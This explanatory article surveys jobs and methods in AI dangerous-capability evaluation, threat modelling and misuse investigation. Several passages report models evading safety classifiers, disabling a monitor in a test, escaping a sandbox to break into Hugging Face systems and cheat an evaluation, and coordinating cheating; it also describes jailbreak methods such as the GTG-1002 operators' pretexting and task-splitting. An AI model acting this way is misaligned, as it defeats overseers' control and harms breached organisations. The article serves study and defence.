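# Roles in AI threat assessment and dangerous-capability evaluation

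## What the work is and who employs people to do it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models that write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. Those abilities are useful to almost everyone, including someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. A model that works for hours without supervision could also do serious damage that nobody asked for. Threat assessment and dangerous-capability evaluation are the work of finding out how realistic such harms are and whether a particular model makes them more likely. AI companies, nonprofits, specialist firms and a few government institutes employ people to do this work.

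Threat assessment means judging how likely and how severe harms from AI are. Dangerous-capability evaluation is narrower. It tests whether a model can do something that a severe harm would require, such as guiding a beginner through laboratory work with a pathogen. Test results inform the threat assessment, but other evidence can also change it. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, put the overall risk from misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intended, at "very low". In September Anthropic put the same risk at "low" for two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

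### Kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, usually used to compare models. SWE-bench measures whether a model can resolve real software problems that programmers have reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. Companies want such scores for reasons unrelated to danger, and Anthropic has a dedicated team for its general evaluation platform, according to its job advert *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*. People who write a dangerous-capability evaluation start from a harm and work back to the skills needed to cause it. The same problems can serve both purposes. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide to current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, counts SWE-bench among the useful signs of a model's capacity for autonomous work.

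The clearest example of a dangerous-capability evaluation is an uplift trial, in which testers measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps. With groups that small, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance, and a good written plan does not show that the person who wrote it could acquire a weapon.

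The Institute listed no uplift trial for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The list cannot have been complete, because Phuong (2024) had already described an OpenAI study in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about her work at Google DeepMind. In that study, two groups planned a biological attack, and the group with a language model produced a slightly better plan.

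Trials of this kind are expensive, so developers try cheaper tests first. The Frontier Model Forum describes three approaches:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer has already judged safe to release, there is little reason to go further.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers, such as competence at the laboratory bench, and checks whether the model can supply it.
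- A threat simulation assessment has people carry out a harmless version of a long stretch of the attack, with and without the model, and compares how often they succeed.

A bottleneck assessment is reliable only if the experts are right about what holds attackers back. A simulation doesn't rely on that assumption, but it needs more people and more time. Anthropic's trial falls between the two, since its participants worked through much of the acquisition problem but only in writing. The Forum warns that these categories overlap in practice and that developers often run the tests in parallel.

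Propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do, while the tests above all measure what it can do. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, it ran an automated audit that scored the model on behaviors such as cooperating with misuse, misleading users and taking alarming steps on its own initiative. Staff also monitored the model's use inside the company and found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions they monitored.

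The two kinds of test can look alike. Phuong described one that sounds like a test of bad behaviour but measured capability. A model had to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocked swear words from its output. To succeed, the model had to work out that the monitor was there and disable it. Because the task required this, the researchers learned whether the model could do it, but little about whether it would do so unprompted.

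Safeguard testing examines the protections around a model. The UK government's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, has built an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's protections across many different requests. Safeguard testers need those protections switched on, while capability testers usually want them off because a model that refuses a task can score as if it were unable to do it. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards, that suits capability testing.

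Red-teaming is more open-ended. People or other models play the adversary and search for failures without a fixed list of questions. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* describes an early exercise in which Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts. The experts learned to converse with the model and jailbreak it, using a private interface without the monitoring that covered public users. They found that models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level. Anthropic also developed quantitative evaluations during the project. It is common for an expert to come across a worrying answer and for an engineer to then turn it into a test that anyone can repeat. A company's "red team" may also do a lot of work other than red-teaming.

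An audit examines the company, for example by comparing the tests a developer has promised to run before each release with the records of what its staff ran. At a meeting with President Trump in September 2026, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The pledge is voluntary and doesn't distinguish auditing from evaluation, although a company can follow its own rules and still release a dangerous model.

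### The chain of work

Work on each harm starts with a threat model and extends to investigating incidents. For example, the threat might be a person with an undergraduate science degree who wants to use an AI model to make a known biological weapon.

A threat modeller begins by writing down who the attacker is, what they would have to do at each stage, where they would probably get stuck, and what help from a model would get them past that point. In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Heaton (2025) opens by asking what it would mean for a model to be dangerous in a particular field, how it could cause a catastrophe, and which capabilities it would need. Some employers make this a separate job. In *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, a job advert still open in July 2026, OpenAI asks for someone to maintain threat models for every kind of misuse and for the ways a model could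 escape human control. This person also works with the testers to make sure their evaluations cover the severe risks, and explains to colleagues why and when an expensive protection is worth building.

Domain specialists and research scientists then design the tests together. For biological threats, a virologist or molecular biologist might judge that a lack of bench skills stops most amateurs, so the team would write tasks to test whether the model can coach a novice through a laboratory protocol. The tests can leave out much of the threat model. Phuong said in 2024 that the link between Google DeepMind's tests and its threat models was "very rough".

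Evaluation engineers run the tests and write most of the field's software. A 2025 Anthropic job advert, *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, gave examples of what the company's engineers had built: a harness (the software that connects a model to tools and a task) that drew out Claude's full ability in one field, isolated environments that could hold thousands of tests at once, an analysis system that cut evaluation time from days to minutes, and monitoring that caught jumps in ability while a model was still in training. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Engineers try different prompts, give the model better tools, allow it more attempts, or train it further on the relevant skills. Without that effort, a low score may reflect the tester's work more than the model's ability. According to Phuong, Google DeepMind's researchers raised their models'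 scores by about 30% within a few weeks once they began working on elicitation.

Someone then has to interpret the results. At Anthropic, a research manager does this for biology. The duties set out in the company's *Research Manager, Biological Safety* (September 2026) include turning results into "deployment recommendations that leadership can act on". Anthropic tests several saved versions of a model during training and bases its conclusion on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It uses automated tests, uplift trials, expert red-teaming and outside assessments, though it may skip the more laborious ones for a model that does not advance the frontier.

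Evaluators often can't say firmly whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Claude Opus 5 passes this threshold. It treated the model as though it did, because Opus 5 was broadly more capable than earlier models it had already treated that way.

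The company's senior leaders decide whether to release a model, and the evaluators advise them. Leaders can release the model as it stands, add protections, limit who has access or hold it back. For Opus 5, Anthropic kept protections such as classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic published the system card alongside the release. It also publishes risk reports, which cover the company's mitigations as well as the properties of its models. In early 2026 it said it expected to publish one every three to six months. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to keep a suitable separation between the staff who assess a model and the staff who develop it, and to decide in advance who is accountable for acting on the results.

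Outside evaluators check some of this work, usually in the days or weeks before release. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself. UK AISI tested the model on cyber ranges, which are mock networks for practising attacks, and ran its own alignment tests. In a newer arrangement, outside assessors work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026.

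After an incident, the work shifts to reconstructing what happened. Threat-intelligence analysts at the companies investigate people who have misused a model. When a model has done something nobody intended, the developer may also bring in outside investigators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, now lists incident investigations alongside its evaluations. The findings go back to the threat modeller, who may learn that attackers used a method nobody had written down.

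### Early history, 2022 to 2024

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop these tests. She founded ARC Evals within the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, and it became independent as METR in December 2023. According to TIME, her group first focused on whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, using it to acquire computing power and running more copies of itself. The researchers gave models every advantage they could think of, and the models were still bad at it. The group did its early testing for OpenAI and Anthropic before there was an agreed standard to test against. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and credited the group for it, and OpenAI committed to a similar policy. METR described the idea at the time as a conditional promise that a developer whose models reach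 a given level of ability will not train a larger model until it has reached a given level of safety.

Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its own framework and a suite of tests. These included hacking puzzles like those security hobbyists solve for practice, conversations in which a model tried to talk volunteers into acting against their own interests, and exercises in self-sufficiency, such as building a product that people would pay for. Phuong reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came two or three months after Gemini 1.0 Ultra, scored about 20% higher than it on most of the tests and about 10% higher on some of the persuasion measures. She also said that the results were well short of the level at which drastic action would be justified. Models have since become much more capable. METR's description of itself used to list finding and fixing new security flaws among the things that AI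 would probably be able to do one day. METR has since removed that item and added a footnote explaining that AI systems can now do this.

### Employers and teams

Most large developers give this work to a named team, but the names can be misleading. Anthropic is the best example. Its Frontier Red Team became known for running the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. But recent evidence indicates that, at least in biology, the Safeguards organisation is now responsible for those tests, as well as for building the company's protections against misuse.

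The older picture was accurate in early 2025. Heaton, a member of the Frontier Red Team, described a group that belonged to both the policy and research organisations. Some of its members built and ran the threshold evaluations, and small sub-teams did threat modelling and research on autonomy, biology and cyber security. In its advert for evaluation engineers, Anthropic called the group "the team behind the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) Evaluations". The listing was removed from the jobs site Built In on 3 September 2025.

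Safeguards was already doing related work. Another 2025 Anthropic advert, *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)*, described a team within Safeguards called Dangerous Asymmetric Harms, which covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as well as cyber attacks. Its members wrote threat models, built classifiers and tested uplift with government laboratories and private firms. A second post on the team combined technical and policy work. Its main task, according to Anthropic, was to create and run cyber evaluations "from low to catastrophic harms".

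In March 2026 Anthropic brought the Frontier Red Team into the new Anthropic Institute, led by company co-founder Jack Clark. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the Institute at around 30 people from three research teams. Job adverts from the same year describe a different job from Heaton's. *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* describes a small team in Anthropic's Policy organisation whose focus for 2026 is self-improving, highly autonomous systems. Its engineers build deliberately adversarial AI agents to study them, then build other agents to detect and defeat them. *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*, from April, uses almost the same wording. According to Anthropic, the team's cyber researchers also work on defence.

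The September 2026 advert for a biological safety manager is the strongest evidence for the current arrangement. It places the scientists and engineers who "design and run capability evaluations against frontier models" under Safeguards and makes their manager responsible for the quality of those evaluations. For cyber security, the 2025 post suggests that Safeguards is the team more likely to run the evaluations, but this evidence is older and the Frontier Red Team still studies models' cyber capabilities. It is unclear who tests whether a model can automate AI research. According to Anthropic, the Alignment Science team conducts alignment assessments before release, which are propensity work, and coordinates with outside evaluators.

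The arrangement in biology is practical because the people who discover what a model can teach an amateur work close to the people who must stop it from teaching those things. It also means that one manager is responsible for both measuring the danger and making sure the protection is good.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field outside the AI companies consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Most specialise. SecureBio, for example, tests AI models' knowledge of biology, while Redwood Research concentrates on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR has moved from measuring what AI agents can do towards studying whether they might act against human intentions and whether anyone would notice. Commercial firms also take part. Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, worked with Anthropic on cyber evaluations of the Claude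 4 models in 2025.

The table lists the main employers as of late 2026. Where a developer's entry describes staff instead of naming a team, those staff do the developer's closest equivalent to the work of OpenAI's Preparedness team.

| Employer and team | Remit | Harms it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness | Forecasts severe risks, maintains the company's safety framework, sets targets for protections | Biological and cyber misuse, attack planning, loss of control, self-improving AI |
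| Anthropic: Safeguards | Runs capability tests in biology, builds classifiers, enforces usage rules | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; cyber attacks |
| Anthropic: Frontier Red Team | Studies highly autonomous systems and builds defences against them | Self-improving AI, cyber attacks, AI in control of physical machines |
| Anthropic: Alignment Science | Assesses models' tendencies before release | Behaviour that developers did not intend |
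| Google DeepMind: frontier safety researchers | Test Gemini models against the company's Frontier Safety Framework | Biological threats, cyber attacks, autonomy, automated AI research |
| Meta: in-house safety staff | Test models under the company's own framework | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI: in-house safety staff | Test models under the company's own framework | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control |
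| METR | Measures AI agents' abilities, assesses developers' risks, investigates incidents | Loss of control, autonomous action |
| Apollo Research | Tests whether models deceive or scheme against their developers | Deception, loss of control |
| SecureBio | Tests models' abilities in biology | Biological weapons |
| RAND | Researches threats and tests models, largely for public policy | Biological weapons, theft of models, wider national security |
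| Transluce | Develops methods for examining how models behave | Unintended behaviour of many kinds |
| Redwood Research | Studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control | Loss of control |
| Irregular | Tests models' hacking abilities for developers | Cyber attacks |
| Government institutes, such as UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models, often by voluntary agreement with developers, and advise government | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons; at UK AISI also weak safeguards and misalignment |

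## Threat modelling: deciding which harms to test for

A developer can't test an AI model for every imaginable harm, so a threat modeller decides which ones to test for. A threat model is a reasoned, step-by-step account of who could use an AI model to cause a given harm and how, or how the model could cause it on its own. If the threat modeller overlooks a harm, engineers probably won't build a test for it, and the system card can look thorough even though it omits that harm.

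At OpenAI the job covers misuse in areas such as biology, cyber security and attack planning, as well as loss of control and self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable ones). It also includes forecasting how these risks will develop, using technical knowledge, simulated attacks and current trends. Forecasts matter because some safeguards take a long time to build, and a company that waits for a test to reveal a dangerous ability may have a finished model before the safeguard is ready.

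The threat modeller checks that the company's tests cover the severe harms, and also works with the leads for biology and cyber security to estimate how much risk would remain once the planned safeguards were in place. That estimate depends on the threat model. For example, a filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests may be enough if an attacker needs two hundred separate answers and loses the account after a few refusals, but it is much less reassuring if the attacker needs only one more answer and can keep asking.

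### From a harm to a test

Most of the method comes from computer security and intelligence work. In its guide to managing cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with the most severe outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and studying past disasters like NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. Developers then write a scenario that describes the attacker, the weaknesses they would exploit, the stages of the attack and the likely damage.

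The US government gives similar advice in the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), published by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Before training a model, a developer should write down who might misuse it, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, how the model could help with each task, and what the harm would be. The advice is voluntary. Consultation on the draft closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed no final version at the end of that year.

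The choice of attacker affects the rest of the threat model, because a step that defeats a hobbyist may be routine for a government. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, sorted possible cyber attacks by target, method and attacker, using a five-level scale of attackers from amateurs to the most capable state operations. They then dropped duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This left nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

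Cyber specialists can list the steps of an attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that divides attacks into 14 kinds of goal, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection. Murray and colleagues left out a goal if failing at it wouldn't stop the attack. The threat modeller then looks for bottlenecks, the steps that currently stop most attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines these as steps that are unlikely to succeed, and contrasts this with the definition used by Rodriguez and colleagues, who counted any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources. The two definitions can pick out different steps, since some steps take a lot of resources but rarely fail.

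The next step is to identify which bottlenecks a model could remove, since there are some it cannot. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that a model may help with only a few of the tasks in a chain, and that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk far more than anything the model can do.

Where a model could help, the threat modeller and the testers turn the bottleneck into an ability they can measure, and someone has to decide how much of that ability is too much. The Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance as a natural reference point. If beginners using the model still do much worse than experts at the key task, the bottleneck is probably still there. This assumes that a person well short of expert level couldn't cause the harm, which the testers can't check with this test.

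The wording of a threshold also determines what kind of test it needs. In the Forum's list of cyber thresholds, Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person who uses a model to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. OpenAI's highest threshold includes a model that can do this against many well-defended systems with no human help. Testers can check OpenAI's threshold by running the model alone, but a direct test of Amazon's needs people with moderate skills. The Forum also notes that companies' frameworks generally don't discuss how the most skilled and best-funded attackers would use a model, although those attackers may be able to do the most harm.

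Scores are hard to interpret without threat modelling. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested 18 models on hazardous biology and chemistry. It could not rule out that most of them had reached its early-warning level in those two fields, and said that any firmer claim would require detailed threat modelling.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what an actor could already do. If a model repeats instructions that anyone can find with a search engine, it adds little risk, however alarming the instructions are. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to compare a model with the tools attackers already have, including other AI models, and to consider how many people would want to cause the harm.

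In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, CSIS intern Carter Musheno compares an actor's progress towards a harm to climbing a ladder towards a gate. The gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that actor, and the rungs are expertise, money, equipment and access. Everyone starts with some rungs, and AI can add more. The remaining gap is the "distance to harm". A model might explain uranium enrichment to an ordinary person, who would still have no centrifuges or uranium. The same explanation could be worth more to a state that already has nuclear scientists and an industrial base. In cyber security almost every rung is digital, so a model can supply more of them.

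Musheno wants evaluators to state the harm, the actor and the bottleneck, and then report how the model changes the speed, scale, reliability or secrecy of the attack. They should also say which physical obstacles remain and whether the same ability helps defenders.

When an attack needs every step to succeed, the chances of success at each step multiply, so help with one step may be worth very little or a great deal depending on the others. The ladder can mislead here because it suggests that every added rung brings the actor a little closer.

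### A worked example

In an invented example, an attacker wants to steal records from a company's network. They must pick a suitable target, get in, gain wider access, avoid detection and copy the data out. Each step has a 0.3 chance of success, and the attack fails if any step fails, so the overall chance of success is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. The table shows what happens when an AI model helps.

| Help from the model | Chance at each step | Overall chance | Compared with no help |
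|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 at all five | 0.24% | 1 |
| A lot of help with one step | 0.9 at one, 0.3 at four | 0.73% | 3 times |
| One step made certain | 1.0 at one, 0.3 at four | 0.81% | 3.3 times |
| Some help with every step | 0.5 at all five | 3.1% | 13 times |

When a harm requires success at five steps, each with a 0.3 chance, moderate help with every step raises the overall chance far more than near-perfect help with one. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 multiplies the chance at a step by about 1.7, so doing that at all five steps multiplies the overall chance by roughly 13. Improving a single step can multiply it by at most 3.3, because a chance can't exceed 1. A team that tested only for expert-level skill at one step could miss the more dangerous model.

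The result is different if one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose the attacker has a 0.8 chance of completing each of four steps and a 0.01 chance of completing the fifth. The overall chance is about 0.41%. A model that makes the four easier steps certain raises it only to 1%. A model that only raises the chance at the hard step from 0.01 to 0.3 takes the overall chance to about 12%, 30 times the original. This is why threat modellers work so hard to find bottlenecks, and why choosing the wrong one is a serious mistake. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of testing whether a model can come up with ideas for new biological threats. A model that fails this test may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine two models, each of which makes up for the other's weakness.

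This arithmetic assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. But real attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of them have a 0.5 chance at every step and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average at the first step is still 0.3, but the overall success rate is now about 1.6%, more than six times the original figure, because attackers who pass one step are more likely to be skilled and therefore more likely to pass the next. If a model then raises everyone's chance to 0.5 at each step, the overall rate rises to 3.1% as before, but this is only double the rate without the model. Assuming independence therefore underestimated the attackers' chance of success without the model and overestimated how much the model helped them.

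Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. In the mixed group above, people who got through the first step would have about a 0.43 chance at the second, because a larger share of them are skilled. Multiplying these probabilities is sound if the experts have accounted for everything that earlier success implies about the attacker, which is hard to do when filling in a long list of estimates.

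The figures so far are also for a single attempt. Murray and colleagues multiply the chance of success by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year and the damage from each success. The number of attempts can matter as much as skill. If each attempt has a 0.24% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have about a 22% chance of at least one success. If each has a 3.1% chance, that rises to 96%.

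The baseline matters too. Suppose the model's help arrives over four releases, each of which raises the chance of success at every step by 0.05. The first release roughly doubles the attacker's overall chance. The relative increase gets a little smaller with each later release, and the last adds about 70%. A developer could call any one of these increases modest, but together they multiply the chance by 13. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this "boiling frog" problem and notes that developers don't share a common baseline. Developers can solve it by comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the attacker with no AI at all, as well as with current tools.

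This is especially relevant to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) favours comparing these models with what is already cheap and accessible, but reports that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. It adds that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm the model might eventually cause.

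### When the adversary is the model

Threat models of misuse start from human attackers, about whom there is plenty of evidence. A threat modeller can study past crimes, talk to investigators and, increasingly, look at cases in which attackers used AI. In threat models of loss of control, the AI model takes the attacker's place, and most of this evidence is unavailable.

Threat modellers ask about a human attacker's money, skills and motive. With an AI model, they ask instead which systems it can reach, what monitoring it would have to get past and what might lead it to act against its developers' intentions. The last question is the hardest, because a thief's motive is easy to understand but a model's behaviour may be an accident of its training. A threat model for loss of control therefore needs evidence of what the AI system tends to do as well as what it can do. This evidence is getting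 harder to collect because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

METR's early work on self-replication used a threat model of this kind. The steps, from earning money to running more copies, are easy to list, but there were no past cases from which to estimate how often each would succeed. There was also no useful baseline. Without AI, the chance of an AI system escaping is zero, so an analyst can't estimate how many times more likely a new model makes it. The analyst has to justify an absolute probability instead, which is harder than estimating a change. Murray and colleagues describe the same difficulty with kinds of cyber attack that don't yet happen.

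Copies of the same model are also less likely than two criminals to behave independently, because the copies have the same training. If one copy tends to evade monitoring in a certain situation, the others probably do too.

Official guidance has been slower to cover this area. The U.S. AI Safety Institute limited its advice to deliberate misuse. *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a response to the first draft from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already pointed out the need for guidance on accidents and misalignment. Shanghai AI Lab's broader approach describes every scenario by its setting, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the threat possible, and applies this scheme to self-replication and deception as well as cyber attacks.

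In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, moved across several systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A threat modeller who had considered only models deliberately trying to gain their freedom might not have predicted a break-in that helped improve a test score.

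CSIS also cites a timeline of events before the attack. Weeks earlier, models in training had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and had used shared infrastructure to coordinate ways of cheating. OpenAI patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated their communication channel. One incident isn't enough to estimate how likely each step is in general, but it shows that a model can complete many of the steps in a row, and that threat modellers shouldn't assume that a patch has removed the threat.

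### Are threat models too speculative?

One reasonable objection to threat models is that they influence expensive decisions but are largely guesswork. The person who writes one chooses both the steps and the probabilities. In the invented intrusion, raising the chance at each step from 0.3 to 0.4 raises the overall chance from 0.24% to 1%. Splitting one step into two, with every step still at 0.3, lowers it to 0.07%. The highest of these estimates is 14 times the lowest, and few people could say from experience which is right. A company eager to release a model could describe a long chain of steps and conclude that the risk is tiny, while staff who wanted stronger safeguards could describe a short one and conclude that the risk is much higher.

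The problem remains when thresholds don't use numbers. Several companies set their cyber thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this ambiguity leaves developers to judge for themselves how much help is acceptable.

Defenders of threat modelling reply that the estimates need not come from one person. Murray and colleagues recruited nine of the 43 cyber security experts they approached. For every quantity in one ransomware scenario, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts explained their reasoning, discussed it in a workshop run by experienced forecasters, and then gave a second set of estimates.

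The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline they had been shown, apparently ignoring it. Another gave the same answers however capable the hypothetical AI model was. Expert elicitation reveals disagreement and makes it harder for one person to choose a convenient number, but all nine experts could still be wrong.

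It is also slow, so for the other eight scenarios Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate the experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the overall increase in risk could differ from the human figure by more than a factor of ten. Across all nine scenarios, they found that the AI systems of late 2025 raised the risk in seven. They had picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help, which weakens this finding. In the other two, the estimated risk fell, which they attribute partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline data supported. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

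A better argument for numbers is that they expose assumptions. If a threat modeller writes that a step has a 0.3 chance, a colleague can dispute that figure, but it is much harder to show that "significantly" was wrong. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues hope for AI risk thresholds like those in aviation, where US regulators require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But explicit assumptions help outsiders only if companies publish them, and companies don't always do so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 0% for its published risk models because it found no evidence that the company had developed one for any area of risk. Companies have good reason to withhold dangerous details, and the review allows for that.

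Developers can revise their threat models in light of real-world evidence. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends comparing past predictions with the actual effects of similar models. If a threat model predicts a tenfold increase in damage from some kind of cyber attack, but the damage stays the same from year to year, the threat model is probably wrong. It can still be hard to tell what an AI model contributed, because victims often conceal attacks, criminals change their methods, and defenders use AI too.

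Revising a threat model after incidents is a much weaker safeguard against rare catastrophes, because the incident that reveals the mistake could be the one the threat model was supposed to help prevent. If the risk had been constant, thirty years without a certain kind of attack would still be consistent with an annual chance of almost 10%. That record would also be a poor guide to next year, when attackers may have a more capable AI model.

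These replies are good enough to justify using threat models to decide what to test. Different experts may well agree that a step is hard for beginners even if they can't agree whether the chance of success is 1% or 5%, and testers can then examine that claim directly. In biology, for example, CSIS reports that beginners wrote better laboratory protocols with AI, while a trial using mid-2025 models found no significant effect on whether beginners completed the laboratory work. However, the replies do not establish that a threshold is set at the right level. A developer who uses a threat model to justify a threshold should publish the result under several plausible sets of assumptions, and should be wary of releasing a model if the decision depends on just one of those sets.

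## Threat intelligence: investigating real misuse

Once people are using a model, the developer can compare its guesses about attackers with what attackers actually do. Threat investigators find accounts misusing the model, work out what the users did and, where possible, who they are, and get the accounts shut down. They also share what they learn with colleagues, other companies and governments.

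OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* job advert asks for someone who can take an investigation from a vague early signal to a firm conclusion. The evidence comes from OpenAI's usage records and safety systems, outside vendors and public sources. The investigator also writes software to speed up the work and uses the findings to improve detection and enforcement. The duties in Anthropic's *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator* advert are similar but focus more on the world outside the company, and include monitoring the dark web, maintaining contacts in government and publishing reports.

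Investigators tend to specialise. Anthropic has advertised one post for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse and another for large-scale abuse, which covers fraud, scams and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

### From a lead to a ban

Some investigations start with an automated alert. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a request that the company's biological safety classifier blocked that May. A user wanted help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators looked further because the research was to take place at a military institute. They found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

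Other leads come from outside the company. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence in Africa, tipped off Anthropic about a Russian-speaking user producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

Investigators then look for links between accounts, websites and people. In one case, shared hosting helped Anthropic trace about 70 seemingly independent news sites to a French advertising agency. Attribution often depends on evidence from outside the AI developer's own records. OpenAI linked some malware developers to Russian-speaking criminal groups because they had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups. Sometimes investigators can only partly identify who is behind an account. Anthropic concluded that a user designing an anti-torpedo system was probably associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, but couldn't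 say which one.

Attackers' own accounts of their work can be useful but are unreliable. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian users who had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The users said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a divisive Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian news outlet had reported one such event, so OpenAI could support that part of their account. But according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026), OpenAI couldn't corroborate everything, and the users had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for.

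A ban may not last long. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days and changed the service to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. This is one reason investigators share findings with competitors.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. It published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them.

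The operators told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences. They had also built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless in isolation. These methods got them past Claude's training to refuse such work for long enough to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The investigators used Claude to analyse much of the data.

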